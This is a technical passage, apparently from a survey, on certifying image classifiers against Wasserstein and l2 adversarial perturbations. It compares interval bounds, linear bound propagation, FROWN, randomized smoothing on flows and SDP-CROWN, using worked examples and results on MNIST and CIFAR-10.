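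Any existing verifier for l1 balls can now certify Wasserstein balls. The user converts the images to flows, replaces the first layer's weights and constants, and runs the verifier unchanged. In their conclusion, Wong and colleagues had listed l1 and Wasserstein attacks among those that do not convert naturally to interval bounds. That is true of intervals on the input, but linear bound propagation had handled l1 balls since 2018.

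The l1 ball of flows includes some that the attacker can't use. A flow may take mass out of a black pixel and leave it with a negative value, so the result isn't an image. A verifier that covers such flows may fail to verify a robust input. Wegel and colleagues therefore add the condition R + Aδ ≥ 0, which requires every pixel to be non-negative. The flows in the l1 ball that satisfy this condition form a convex polytope, a region bounded by finitely many linear inequalities.

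The flows in the polytope produce exactly the images in the Wasserstein ball. A complete verifier, one that settles every case given enough time, would therefore find the exact radius at which the classification first changes. An incomplete verifier, such as one based on linear bounds, still gives only a lower bound on that radius.

Both versions are easy to compute for a linear classifier. Over the l1 ball, the certified radius against one rival class is the margin divided by the largest difference between its weights on adjacent pixels. In the example Wegel and colleagues show, requiring non-negative pixels made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large. Without that requirement, the nearest "adversarial example" had negative pixels.

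"Exact" here refers to a ball with no upper limit on pixel values. Adding that limit gives a smaller polytope, and the difference can be large on MNIST. At a radius of 0.1, Wu and colleagues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 42.6% when they ignored the limit, but only to 63.4% when they corrected the finished images to bring them within the limit. The correction probably also weakened the attack, so the larger set may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, where few pixels are close to white, accuracy at a radius of 0.005 was 0.2% without the correction and 3.4% with it.

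### How far a first-layer unit can move

The same algebra gives a range for each first-layer unit, and IBP could continue from these ranges. There appears to be no published test of IBP used this way, so the following is only a derivation.

Let w be the weights of one unit, and let D be the largest absolute difference between its weights on any two adjacent pixels. A flow δ changes the unit by the sum, over all borders, of the weight difference at the border times the mass that crosses it. No weight difference exceeds D, and the absolute amounts of mass add up to at most ε. So the unit changes by at most εD in either direction:

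w·x − εD ≤ w·x' ≤ w·x + εD.

The unit's constant shifts all three terms equally. If the network takes ordinary brightnesses instead of normalised mass, εD must be multiplied by the image's total brightness. The inequality is a case of Kantorovich duality, a standard result in optimal transport. Wong and colleagues mention this duality as a possible way to speed up their attack.

The row of four pixels shows how much the change of starting point helps. Each pixel holds 0.25, the radius is 0.25, and the unit has weights (1, 2, 3, 4), so its value on the unaltered row is 2.5. The attacker can empty any pixel into a neighbour or double it from a neighbour, so the bounding box gives each pixel the interval [0, 0.5]. Over this box, the unit's lower limit is 0, with every pixel empty, and its upper limit is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 5, with every pixel doubled.

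Neither is possible, because the total mass is fixed at 1. Putting all the mass on the first pixel gives the unit a value of 1, and putting it all on the last gives 4, so no row of total mass 1 can give a value outside [1, 4]. The interval [0, 5] is therefore vacuous in the strict sense, since it excludes none of these rows.

With flows, the weights become wA = (1, 1, 1). The largest entry is 1, so the unit changes by at most 0.25 × 1, and its range is [2.25, 2.75]. The attacker can reach either end by moving 0.25 of mass one pixel right or left.

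| How the range is computed | Range of the unit |
|---|---|
| An interval of [0, 0.5] for each pixel | [0, 5] |
| The same intervals, with the total mass fixed at 1 | [1.5, 3.5] |
| An interval of [−0.25, 0.25] for each entry of the flow | [1.75, 3.25] |
| The l1 ball of flows | [2.25, 2.75] |
| True range | [2.25, 2.75] |

The middle rows show that two simpler repairs are too loose. Fixing the total mass helps, but the range is still four times too wide. Running ordinary IBP on the flows, with a separate interval for each border, lets the attacker use the whole budget at every border at once. The row of four pixels has only three borders, so the error would be correspondingly larger for an MNIST image, which has 1,512. The gain comes from maximising over the whole l1 ball before computing any intervals.

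This settles part of the 2019 claim by showing that intervals as such are compatible with the Wasserstein distance. A ReLU needs an interval for its pre-activation, and intervals on pixels are only one way to obtain it. At a radius of 0.1, where the pixel intervals for a digit are almost all [0, 1], the first-layer interval is at most 0.2·D wide in units of normalised mass. If pixels had no upper limit, the unit's value over all images of the same total mass would range from its smallest weight to its largest. D is at most the width of that range, so the interval covers at most a fifth of it.

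Wong and colleagues also state that provable defences against this attack will need "fundamentally new techniques". This looks too strong for small networks, because linear bounds for l1 balls already existed and the paper's appendix gives an algorithm for the linear maximisation. These pieces may not be enough for large networks.

### Smooth and rough weights

The first-layer range is tighter when neighbouring pixels have similar weights. For example, suppose two units each take a whole MNIST image as input and have weights between −1 and 1. The first unit's weights rise evenly from the left edge to the right, so horizontal neighbours differ by 2/27, or about 0.07. The second unit's weights alternate between −1 and 1 like a chessboard, so neighbours differ by 2. With a radius of 0.01 and a digit whose total brightness is 100, the first unit can change by about 0.07 and the second by 2.

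The chessboard is the worst case for weights of this size, since no two weights can differ by more than twice the largest one. Even so, the first-layer range is much narrower than the range from the pixel box. In the box at this radius, the roughly 600 black pixels can gain at least 60 units of brightness in total. About half of them have a weight of 1, so the chessboard unit can rise by at least 30, which is fifteen times as far as the attacker can move it.

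Small convolutional filters gain less. A unit that averages a three-by-three patch has a weight of 1/9 on each pixel in the patch and 0 on every other pixel, so the largest difference between adjacent weights is 1/9, at the edge of the patch. If the attacker's budget is B (the radius times the total brightness) and the pixel values have room to change, the unit changes by at most B/9, whereas the pixel box allows a change of B. The bound improves by a factor of nine, the number of pixels in the filter. A single-pixel filter would gain nothing, because its unit is a rescaled pixel.

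Colour adds little difficulty because mass stays in its own channel, so only differences between neighbours in the same channel matter. If each channel is normalised separately and the three distances share one budget, the attacker does best to use the whole budget on the channel where total brightness times the largest such difference is greatest.

Certified training could make the weights smoother by directly penalising large differences between neighbouring weights, because the bound εD takes little compute and depends on the image only through its total brightness. It is unclear how much smooth first-layer weights would reduce accuracy, since detecting an edge requires weights that change quickly.

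Rough weights can also raise D even where the attacker can barely use them. The outer pixels of MNIST images are nearly always black, and plain training leaves the weights on an always-black pixel at their random starting values. Two such weights may differ a lot by chance, which raises D even though hardly any mass can reach those pixels.

### The exact range

The support function corrects this, because it takes account of where the mass is. The formula that Wu and colleagues use in their attack, with the unit's weights w as the coefficients, gives the largest value over the Wasserstein ball:

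min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + Σ_i x_i · max_j (w_j − λC_ij) ],

and replacing w with −w gives the smallest value. The formula holds for straight-line distance as well as city-block distance, with the matching cost matrix C. Setting λ = D gives back the simpler bound. With that penalty on movement, no move pays for itself, so the inner maximum is w_i for every pixel and the total is w·x + εD. The exact range is therefore never wider than the simple one.

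In the row of four pixels, sending all the mass to the last pixel is optimal when λ is below 1, and the expression equals 4 − 1.25λ. When λ is 1 or more, all the mass can stay where it is, and the expression equals 2.5 + 0.25λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where both equal 2.75, the upper limit in the table.

The two bounds differ when the steepest change in the weights lies away from the mass. With the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), weights (1, 2, 3, 13) and the same radius of 0.25, the unit starts at 1.5. The largest difference between adjacent weights is 10, between the two black pixels, so the simple bound is [−1, 4]. To reach 4, the attacker would have to take 0.25 out of the third pixel, which is empty. The best real attack uses the full radius to move 0.125 two pixels, from the second to the fourth, and raises the unit by 0.125 × 11 = 1.375. The exact range is [1.25, 2.875].

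The pixel box gives [0.75, 4.625] for this unit, so its lower limit is tighter than that of the simple bound. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the tighter limit at each end. This is unnecessary with the exact range, which always lies inside the other two.

Computing the exact range takes more work. Evaluating the formula at one value of λ means comparing every pixel with every other, which takes n² operations for n pixels. The search over λ takes few steps, and a similar search in the attacks by Wu and colleagues usually stopped after 15. But the verifier needs two searches for each unit. For an MNIST network with 100 first-layer units, this comes to about 1.8 billion operations per image, compared with 78,400 multiplications to compute the layer once.

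The attacks save time by letting mass move only within a small square around each pixel. A certificate can't safely do this, but it can reuse the inner maxima, which depend on the weights and on λ but not on the image. For a trained network, the verifier can choose, say, 15 values of λ for each limit and compute the inner maxima once. Each image then needs one multiplication by each stored array, about as much work as 30 passes through the first layer. The result is still valid because every λ gives a valid bound. During training, the weights change at every step, so the arrays would need constant recomputation and the simple bound is more practical.

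### What later layers still lose

Exact ranges for every first-layer unit don't give an exact output range, because IBP then bounds the output as if the attacker could use the full budget on each unit separately.

If we add a second unit with weights (4, 3, 2, 1) to the row of four equal pixels, and the output is the sum of the two units, the combined weights are (5, 5, 5, 5). Both units are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and since the total mass is 1, the output is always exactly 5. Each unit has the range [2.25, 2.75], so IBP gives the output the range [4.5, 5.5]. Starting from the pixel box, IBP would give [0, 10].

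This loss can be severe in a convolutional network. Suppose the first layer applies the three-by-three averaging filter at every position of a 32-by-32 image. Each of the 1,024 units can change by B/9, and IBP allows them all to do so at once, for a total absolute change of about 114B, compared with 1,024B under the pixel box. The true maximum is about 0.67B, reached by moving mass B by one pixel, which changes six units by B/9 each. The starting intervals therefore overstate the layer's total change by a factor of about 170, although each interval is exact for its own unit.

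The argument against pixel intervals applies again one layer later, in a weaker form. A large, smooth first-layer filter combines many pixels before the intervals begin, so the bounds loosen less afterwards. With small filters, most of the combining happens in later layers, where IBP no longer accounts for the budget that the units share.

Depth then multiplies the error. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers in a linear network whose layers preserve lengths, although the true range does not grow. For example, suppose each layer turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Two layers return the original pair, but each multiplies the interval radii by √2, so together they double them. After 20 layers the output equals the input, but the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Starting with a radius nine times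 smaller makes the final intervals nine times smaller, but it doesn't slow the growth.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss because it applies the l1 formula only at the end. For flows, applying the formula means finding the largest difference between adjacent coefficients. In the two-unit example, the coefficients are (5, 5, 5, 5), so the largest difference is zero and the bound is exactly 5.

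Linear bounds already require more computation than IBP, and they require even more when applied to flows. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the computation for linear bounds, unlike that for IBP, grows in proportion to the number of input coordinates, and a flow has about twice as many coordinates as its image.

### A test on MNIST

Wegel and colleagues tested the idea with FROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds. FROWN is a refinement of CROWN that Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) had developed for norm balls in *Fastened CROWN*.

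CROWN uses the same two lines for a ReLU whichever later unit it is bounding. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for one fixed pair of lines per ReLU, CROWN already finds the best possible bound, so a slower linear-programming solver would not improve it. A tighter bound therefore requires better lines, which FROWN chooses separately for each later unit. Where the slope of a lower line is free, FROWN adjusts it by gradient descent until the unit's bound stops improving. It runs a separate optimisation for the upper and lower limits of every unit beyond the first layer.

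On MNIST networks, this increased the average certified l1 radius over CROWN by 9% with five layers of 100 ReLUs and by 30% with 20 layers of 20 units. Both results are for ordinary l1 balls of pixel changes, without flows.

Wegel and colleagues applied FROWN to flows for a three-layer fully connected network, on 100 MNIST images. They repeated the test with six reference images: two of random noise, two with all the mass on one random pixel, and two MNIST digits. The certified radii from FROWN were about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier of the kind Levine and Feizi proposed, whose underlying network had a similar accuracy of around 98%.

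This is encouraging, but several details are missing. Levine and Feizi publish their radii for straight-line distance, while the theorem on flows gives radii for city-block distance. If Wegel and colleagues did not convert between the two, the factor of four shrinks to about 2.8. They also call their results "fine-tuned", a word they use both for requiring non-negative pixels and for choosing the best reference image, without specifying which they mean here. Lyu and colleagues derive FROWN's closed-form bounds for norm balls, so the polytope would have needed an extra optimisation step.

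The choice of reference image R should not affect the certified radius. The flow δ_x leads from R to x, so a further flow δ produces R + A(δ_x + δ) = x + Aδ, which does not depend on R. The first layer therefore receives the same set of images for every reference, and the linear bounds on that set are also the same. Yet Wegel and colleagues found that the radii for individual images differed considerably between the six references, although the averages over all images were very similar. They therefore suggest certifying each image with several references and keeping the largest radius, which they report as a substantial improvement.

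The differences must therefore come from something other than the geometry, such as the gradient search in FROWN or a setting that changed between runs, but the paper does not identify the cause. Keeping the largest of several radii is sound as long as each is a valid certificate against every rival class, but running the search several times with one reference might work just as well.

Wegel and colleagues are careful about the comparison with smoothing, and do not claim better guarantees in general. The guarantee from smoothing doesn't depend on the network's depth or type, whereas FROWN scales very badly with depth. The running times that Lyu and colleagues report for l1 balls on MNIST show how quickly the cost rises:

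| Network | FROWN, seconds per image | Linear-programming solver, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 units | 1.7 | 195 |
| 20 layers of 20 units | 36 | 1,301 |
| 5 layers of 100 units | 13 | more than 6,000 |
| 7 layers of 100 units | 55 | more than 10,000 |

FROWN took 21 times as long when the network was four times as deep, and four times as long when a network of width 100 grew from five layers to seven. For CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 units per layer, Lyu and colleagues had to optimise the units in groups instead of one at a time. With this grouping, FROWN's l1 radius for the four-layer network was less than 1% larger than CROWN's.

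The test on flows was far smaller than any of this, covering one small network and one easy dataset of greyscale images. Wegel and colleagues call for large experiments and for trying other verifiers. They also did not train the network to suit the bounds, although such training made loose bounds useful in work on l∞ balls. For flows, the version of this training that takes little compute would be IBP with first-layer radii of εD.

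## Random noise on flows: a certificate without bounds on units

Linear bounds on flows become slow to compute as a network gets deeper, and interval bounds become loose. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it computes no bounds on the network's units. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which provably can't change quickly as the input changes. Levine and Feizi apply it to the Wasserstein ball by adding the noise to flows.

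### Why a vote changes slowly

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by running the network on thousands of copies with random noise added and returning the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight robustness guarantee for this method with Gaussian noise and l2 balls. They reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5, and knew of no other certified defence that was feasible on that dataset.

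Laplace noise is the usual choice for l1 balls. Its density at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale. Suppose an attacker changes the input by r in the l1 norm. The attacked input can produce the same noisy copies as the original, but with different probabilities. A shift of s in one coordinate changes the density of a copy by a factor of at most e^(s/b). These factors multiply across coordinates, so the overall factor is at most e^(r/b).

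The network gives a given noisy copy the same answer whichever input it came from. The vote share of a class is the total probability of all copies that the network assigns to that class, so the attack can't multiply or divide this share by more than e^(r/b). For r = b, the factor is about 2.7. A class with 99% of the vote then keeps at least 36%, while the other classes together rise from 1% to at most 2.7%, so the winner stays the same.

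This argument does not depend on the network's weights, layers or activation functions. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) describes smoothing as a black-box technique adaptable to many data types and threat models. This generality also makes the certificate pessimistic, because it has to hold for every classifier that would produce the same votes, and some of these are much more fragile than the network being certified. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls this loss "underestimation", the gap between what noisy queries can prove and the best guarantee that is true of the particular classifier.

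### Laplace noise on flows

Levine and Feizi draw an independent Laplace sample for each border between adjacent pixels (1,512 borders in an MNIST image) and move that amount of mass across the border. The network then classifies the resulting image. Like any flow, the noise leaves the total brightness unchanged.

The l1 argument carries over directly. If an attacked image lies within city-block Wasserstein distance ρ of the original, some flow of l1 norm at most ρ leads from one to the other. Adding noise to the attacked image therefore has the same effect as adding noise to the original after shifting the flow by at most ρ. Let p be the vote share of the winner and q the largest share of any other class. The winner stays the same throughout the ball if

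p ≥ e^(2√2·ρ/σ) · q.

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which for a Laplace distribution is √2 times the scale b. The exponent is therefore 2ρ/b, since the winning class's probability can fall by a factor of at most e^(ρ/b) and the rival's can rise by at most the same factor.

Levine and Feizi make two changes before using the condition. They replace q with 1 − p, the combined share of all other classes, so that they only have to estimate one share. They also convert the city-block radius ρ to a straight-line radius ρ₂ by dividing it by √2, so ρ = √2·ρ₂. With both changes, the condition becomes

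p ≥ e^(4ρ₂/σ) · (1 − p), or equivalently ρ₂ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

The first Wasserstein certificate required only a change of coordinates and a known theorem, the l1 certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues (2019).

### One certificate from votes to radius

The true vote share is unknown, so the user has to estimate it by sampling. Levine and Feizi adapt the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. They classify 1,000 noisy copies to guess the winner, then 10,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its share at 95% confidence. The second batch has to be fresh because reusing the first would overestimate the share of a class that won partly by luck.

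If σ is 0.01 and 9,900 of the 10,000 copies receive the winning label, the true share is at least about 0.988 at 95% confidence, or odds of 84 to 1. The natural logarithm of 84 is 4.43, so the certified radius is 0.0025 × 4.43, or about 0.011. For city-block distance, it would be about 0.016.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the true share may be as low as 0.9997, which gives a radius of about 2.03σ. Ten times as many copies, all in agreement, would only raise this limit to 2.6σ. On MNIST, at the lowest noise level that Levine and Feizi tested (σ = 0.005), the median certified radius was 0.0101, exactly at the limit. All copies must therefore have agreed for at least half of the images, and using more copies per image might have given larger certified radii.

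### Why flow noise does less harm than pixel noise

A larger σ increases the radius for a given vote share, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers the vote share. The method therefore works best with noise that hides little of the information the network uses to classify the images.

An alternative is to add independent Laplace noise to each pixel. Moving the normalised image a Wasserstein distance of ρ₂ changes it by at most 2ρ₂ in the l1 norm, so an ordinary l1 certificate with radius 2ρ₂ covers the Wasserstein ball. Levine and Feizi use this as their baseline. For the same σ and vote share, the baseline's certified radius is smaller than that of flow noise by a factor of √2.

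The measured difference is larger, because networks classify images with flow noise more accurately than images with pixel noise. The total brightness of a patch of k by k pixels may show whether part of a digit passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent numbers to this total, so its variance is k²σ². With flow noise, mass that moves between two pixels inside the patch leaves the total unchanged. Only flows across the 4k pixel borders around the edge of the patch change it, so the variance is 4kσ².

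Pixel noise and flow noise give the sum over a patch of four by four pixels the same variance. For a patch of 14 by 14, the variance is 196σ² with pixel noise and 56σ² with flow noise, so flow noise nearly halves the standard deviation. For patches smaller than four by four, flow noise gives the larger variance. A single pixel receives flow noise across four borders, which gives it a variance of 4σ², compared with σ² for pixel noise.

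Flow noise therefore blurs fine detail and preserves coarse shapes, and the noise in each pixel is large. In a digit with a total brightness of 100, a white pixel holds 0.01 of the mass. At σ = 0.01, flow noise in a typical pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02, twice the difference between black and white. Many pixels become negative, so the noisy copies aren't valid images. A network that Levine and Feizi trained on such copies still classified 94.95% of them correctly, compared with 89.32% for a network trained and tested on pixel noise with the same σ.

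### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives results for MNIST. The median radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. Accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the vote classifies correctly.

| σ | Flow noise: accuracy | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Pixel noise: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
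| 0.005 | 98.71% | 0.0101 | 98.87% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98% | 0.0132 | 97.44% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99% | 0.0095 | 91.11% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22% | 0 | 61.44% | 0 |

The best median for flow noise is 0.0132, a little over twice the 0.0062 for pixel noise. At equal σ, the ratio grows from 1.6 at the lowest noise level to 3.2 at σ = 0.02. The median drops to zero at σ = 0.05 even though the vote is right on 74% of the images, because a certificate requires more than half of all votes and the winning class among ten may have fewer.

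Voting also corrects many of the network's errors. At σ = 0.02, the network classifies 79.72% of individual noisy copies correctly, but the vote is correct on 93.99% of the images.

On CIFAR-10, the best median radius was 0.000223, reached at σ = 0.0002 with 77.57% accuracy. With a quarter of that noise, the median radius was 0.000101 and accuracy was 87.01%. Choosing the noise level with the best radius therefore lowers accuracy by more than nine points on CIFAR-10, compared with less than one point on MNIST.

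On a digit with a total brightness of 100, a radius of 0.0132 lets the attacker move 1.3 white pixels' worth of brightness by one pixel, or about an eighth of one white pixel's worth by ten pixels. A five-degree rotation, which Hu and colleagues put at a distance of 0.5, moves an image almost 40 times as far. For colour images, Levine and Feizi normalise all three channels together, so a typical CIFAR-10 photograph has a total of about 1,440. The radius of 0.000223 then lets the attacker move a third of one full channel value by one pixel.

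Even for these small perturbations, pixel intervals do worse than flow noise. At a radius of 0.01, the bounding box of a digit with a total brightness of 100 and strokes at most two pixels wide contains the all-black image, so two such digits from different classes can't both be certified from their boxes. Flow noise certifies at least half of the MNIST test set at a slightly larger radius.

### The gap between proof and attack

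Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier. A vote has no useful gradient, because a small change to the image usually changes no individual answer, so they attacked the average of the network's class probabilities over 128 noisy copies. They used the full vote over 10,000 copies to check whether each step had succeeded, and counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

The median radius that the classifier withstood was about a hundred times the median certified radius. The classifier did better than an undefended network, but against large perturbations it did worse than the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues, which has no certificate.

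Part of the hundredfold gap probably comes from using the weak 2019 attack. Hu and colleagues report that the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network fell from 0.443 with that attack to 0.135 with theirs. Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary network's accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 40.1% under the old attack and 0.0% under their exact one. Neither paper's main experiments include a smoothed classifier. If the radius that a smoothed classifier withstands shrank by the same factor as in the test by Hu and colleagues, the gap would be about thirtyfold. The remaining gap would come from some mixture of attacks that are still too weak and a certificate that is too pessimistic.

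### What the method costs

Certifying one image takes 11,000 runs of the network, compared with the equivalent of about two for IBP. Even classifying an image without a certificate took 10,000 runs in these experiments. But the number of runs doesn't grow with the network's depth, and the network needs only ordinary training on noisy images, with no bounds to compute.

The guarantee is probabilistic. At 95% confidence, the procedure may overstate the vote share for up to one image in twenty. An overstated share voids the proof for that image, though it doesn't mean that an attack exists. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would lower the limit for a unanimous vote only modestly, from 2.03σ to 1.82σ.

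The certificate also applies to a different classifier. IBP and linear bounds certify the network itself, whereas smoothing certifies the vote. The underlying network may be as fragile as any other, so running it only once per image to save time gives no guarantee. The vote can also abstain when the sample has no clear winner, although this happened on only 0.19% of MNIST images at σ = 0.01.

### Sharper bounds and later work

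*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) contains a better bound for Laplace noise and l1 balls. The condition that Levine and Feizi use ignores the fact that vote shares add up to 100%. With a share of 99%, their condition fails once r exceeds 2.3b, because the winner might have fallen to 10% and a rival might have risen to 10%. But if all the rivals together have at most 10%, the winner must still have 90%. The winner is safe until the rivals could reach half of the vote, which gives

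r = b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

For a share of 99%, this is 3.9b, or 1.7 times as far. The bound also holds for noise on flows, since it doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent. Applied to the vote shares that produced the published medians, it would raise the MNIST radius from 0.0132 to about 0.023 and the CIFAR-10 radius from 0.000223 to about 0.00038, without new training or sampling. These larger radii are calculated from the published figures, and no published Wasserstein certificate appears to use the sharper bound.

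If the classifier can be any function of the flow, the vote share alone can't certify a larger radius. A classifier that thresholds the flow across a single border changes its answer at exactly this radius. However, an image classifier can't always determine the flow across a single border, because mass that circulates around four pixels doesn't change the image. A proof that used this fact might certify a somewhat larger radius.

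The sharper bound is also easier to misuse. It requires the winner's share of all noisy copies, so the user can't discard some copies and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) includes an example with Gaussian noise in which a filter keeps only the copies on which the network is confident, and 58% of these vote for the winner. The standard formula then gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. The older Laplace condition would remain valid under a fixed filter of this kind, because it depends only on the ratio between two shares, and discarding copies divides both by the same number.

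Certificates for ordinary l1 balls have kept improving. For CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 0.5, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists a certified accuracy of 55.7% with the bound of Lecuyer and colleagues, 60.4% with a later bound for the same type of noise, and 84.3% with its own method. At a radius of 3, its method reaches 76.1%, while the older bounds give about 7%. The paper calls its certificates statistically sound, but the method replaces the network with a linear approximation near the input, so its figures are comparable with the others only if it also accounts for the approximation error. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) gives certificates for l1 balls without random sampling. If its method carried over to flows, it would remove the chance of error, but nobody appears to have tested this.

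Few later certificates seem to exist for the Wasserstein ball around a single input. The main one for images is the flow verifier of Wegel and colleagues, who reported radii about four times as large on a small MNIST network. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied Wasserstein smoothing to time series, where the representation is simpler because only one flow leads from one series to another. The defence improved accuracy somewhat against small attacks but gave no reasonable protection on two examples with perturbations of about 0.06. The paper describes its success as limited and calls for stronger certificates.

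Some other papers use similar terms for a different problem. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) combines randomised smoothing with a Wasserstein ball, but the ball is around the data distribution. Its attacker spreads one budget over the whole test set and may leave the most robust images unchanged. The guarantee therefore covers average accuracy, not the prediction for any particular image.

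## Euclidean balls: a norm ball that a box already fits badly

Interval bounds can fail for norms as well as for other distances such as Wasserstein. The bounding box of an l2 ball is so much larger than the ball that verifiers built on per-unit intervals certify almost nothing on some networks where a far cruder method succeeds. How well interval bounds work depends on how closely a box fits the threat set, whether or not that set is a norm ball.

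### How far the box reaches

The bounding box of an l2 ball of radius ρ lets every coordinate move by up to ρ in either direction at once, although the whole change can have length at most ρ. At a corner of the box, all n coordinates have moved by ρ, so the change has length √(nρ²) = √n·ρ. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so the corners are 28 times as far from the original image as the attacker can go. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is about 55.

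Most of the box lies far outside the ball. For a random point in the box, the squared change in each coordinate averages ρ²/3, so a typical point is about √(n/3) times the radius from the center, or about 16 times for MNIST and 32 times for CIFAR-10. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 doesn't fix this at radii up to 0.5, because every pixel can still move by ρ in at least one direction.

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the reason standard verifiers do badly on l2 balls. One of its experiments uses a radius of 24/255 on CIFAR-10, which lets the attacker change one colour value by 24 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by less than half a step each. The box allows a change of 24 steps in every value at once, three times the largest l∞ radius in the CIFAR-10 results above. Another experiment uses a radius of 1 on MNIST, which lets the attacker turn any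 one black pixel fully white, so every pixel interval is [0, 1] and the box excludes no image.

### The first layer escapes

As with flows, the first layer doesn't need the box. Hölder's inequality states that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here w holds the weights of a first-layer unit, δ is the change to the input, and ‖·‖_p is the l_p norm. For p = 2, q is also 2, so the unit's value can change by at most ρ‖w‖_2 in either direction. The attacker reaches the upper end by changing the image in proportion to w, so the range is exact. The bound εD for flows comes from the same inequality with p = 1 and q = ∞. Akinwande and colleagues note that the closed-form last step of linear bound propagation also comes from it.

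The box gives a maximum change of ρ‖w‖_1 instead of the exact ρ‖w‖_2. The ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 lies between 1 and the square root of the number of non-zero weights. For a unit connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the exact range can be up to 28 times narrower than the box's, and is about 22 times narrower if the weights are normally distributed around zero. A four-by-four filter on a colour image has 48 weights, so its exact range is at most 6.9 times narrower.

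### The loss returns at the ReLUs

Linear bound propagation accounts for the l2 ball by applying Hölder's inequality at the end, but it chooses the straight line for each ReLU from that unit's interval alone. The resulting bound has to hold for every combination of values in those intervals, including combinations that no input in the ball produces.

Chiu and colleagues illustrate this with the function −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) on a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each coordinate lies in [−1, 1], where the linear upper bound on the ReLU is x/2 + 1/2. This gives the function a lower bound of −(x1 + x2)/2 − 1.

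The slopes are fine, but the constant −1 is too low for the disc. Since ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, the function differs from −(x1 + x2)/2 by exactly −(|x1| + |x2|)/2. This difference reaches −1 at the corners of the box. Over the disc, |x1| + |x2| never exceeds √2, so the constant can be raised to about −0.71. The minimum of the bound over the disc is then about −1.41, which is the true minimum of the function.

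The gap widens with more units. The table gives lower bounds for the same function with 2 and with 100 coordinates, each over the ball of radius 1.

| Method | 2 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −2 | −100 |
| Linear bounds, constant valid over the box | −1.71 | −55 |
| Linear bounds, constant valid over the ball | −1.41 | −10 |
| True minimum | −1.41 | −10 |

### How SDP-CROWN corrects the constants

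Semidefinite programming (SDP), an optimisation method, can constrain products of pairs of unknowns, so it can limit the joint length of all the changes in a layer. Earlier SDP verifiers were accurate but used about n² parameters for a layer of n units. Their running time grew with the cube of n, which made them impractical beyond about 10,000 units. SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer to ordinary linear bound propagation.

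It works in four steps:

1. Run linear bound propagation as usual, using intervals to choose the slopes.
2. For each layer, compute the radius of a ball that contains all its pre-activations. This is the input radius times the spectral norms of the weight matrices so far. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never moves two points further apart.
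3. Replace each layer's constant with one that is valid over this ball.
4. Adjust the slopes and the new parameters by gradient steps to raise the final bound. The experiments used 300 steps.

Only the third step is new. Let z be the pre-activations of a layer, ẑ the centre of their ball and ρ its radius. Let c be the coefficients of the units after the ReLU, and g the slopes. The best constant is the smallest value of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball. Chiu and colleagues bound it with a semidefinite programme, but a simpler penalty argument gives the same formula.

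Add the term (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²) for some positive λ. Inside the ball this term is never positive, so it can only lower the value there. The smallest value of the new expression over all z, inside the ball or not, is therefore a valid constant. Dropping the restriction to the ball splits the problem into one small minimisation per unit, and the result is

h = −½ [ λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/λ) Σ_i φ_i² ], where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

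Every positive λ is valid, as with the multiplier in the Wasserstein formula, and a search finds the best one. In the disc example, h = −½(λ + 1/(2λ)), which is highest at λ = 0.71 and gives the constant −0.71. Chiu and colleagues prove that when the ball is centred on zero, the constant is always the best possible and improves on the box by at most a factor of √n. For other centres they have only experimental evidence.

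The SDP-CROWN paper's worked example of a full network is less convincing. The network has three layers and two inputs, and SDP-CROWN raises the lower bound from −2 to −1.41, the true minimum. But the example takes the second layer's intervals from IBP, which gives ±2. Linear bounds with Hölder's inequality narrow these intervals to ±1.41, and ordinary linear bound propagation then also reaches −1.41.

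### Certified accuracy on networks of up to 65,546 units

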